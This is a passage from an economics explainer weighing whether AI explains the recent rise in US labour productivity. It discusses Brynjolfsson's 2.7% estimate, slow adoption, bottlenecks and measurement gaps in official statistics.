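In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains had started to appear. He estimated that US labour productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Other economists accept that productivity picked up but doubt that AI was the main reason.

Anything that changes output or hours worked changes labour productivity. Statisticians revise both figures for years, and Brynjolfsson's estimate relied on a revision that cut the number of jobs. Companies that stop hiring because they are nervous about the economy also get more output per hour for a while, because the remaining staff work harder. Building data centres adds to measured output whether or not anyone benefits from using the AI that runs in them.

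The survey of executives gives another reason for doubt. If AI caused the whole acceleration of 1.3 percentage points and four fifths of firms had no gain, the remaining fifth must have gained 6.5% in a single year. That is possible if the gains went to a few very large technology companies, but it is more than the 4% that European firms gained from adopting AI. AI may well account for some of the acceleration, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for most.

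### Why the effect on the economy looks small

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. By Allen's figures, about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If those firms did 18% of the work and used AI wherever it helps, Anthropic's 18% gain would shrink to about 3.2% overall. Over three years, that is still more than one percentage point a year, which should be visible. But many firms that have AI barely use it, and access takes time to turn into output. Even the company that gave its developers unlimited tools and a target took ten months to double its pull requests. Slow adoption therefore explains a good part of the gap, but only if it includes slow uptake within firms that have already bought AI.

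Bottlenecks sharply limit the gains in software, where 17 times the code led to 1.3 times the releases. Across the economy, the table suggests they would roughly halve the gain. They may reduce it more within jobs than between them, because an agent that drafts a report in a minute doesn't shorten a week's wait for approval. Companies can remove some bottlenecks by reorganising, and Anthropic notes that reorganising produced the largest gains from earlier technologies.

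Some of the gain may be real but unmeasured. Coyle and Poquiz note that official statistics have no separate category for the AI services companies buy. They add that AI built into existing software, such as Microsoft Office, should count as an improvement in quality, but that this is hard to adjust for. Statisticians also value much of the content and software that companies make for themselves at what it cost to produce, so if an agent builds in a day a tool that used to take two months, they count it as a day's work.

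Much of this obscures where a gain came from, but the gain is still counted. If the tool helps the company sell more, the extra sales still count in GDP. Most of what the accounts permanently miss is the benefit to people who use AI free at home. Brynjolfsson's team put the total benefit to American users at $183 billion a year, about 0.6% of GDP. Adding all of it would raise annual growth since chatbots became popular by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to close a gap of one or two points.

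Overstated task gains could account for more than any of the others. The theorem gives 18% for a fivefold speedup and 7.6% for a twofold speedup. It gives 2.9% for the 1.3-fold speedup that Zeinali and colleagues measured when experts used AI on professional tasks. With 18% of firms using AI, that 2.9% becomes 0.5% in total, or less than 0.2 points a year over three years. Revisions to the official growth rate are often larger than that.
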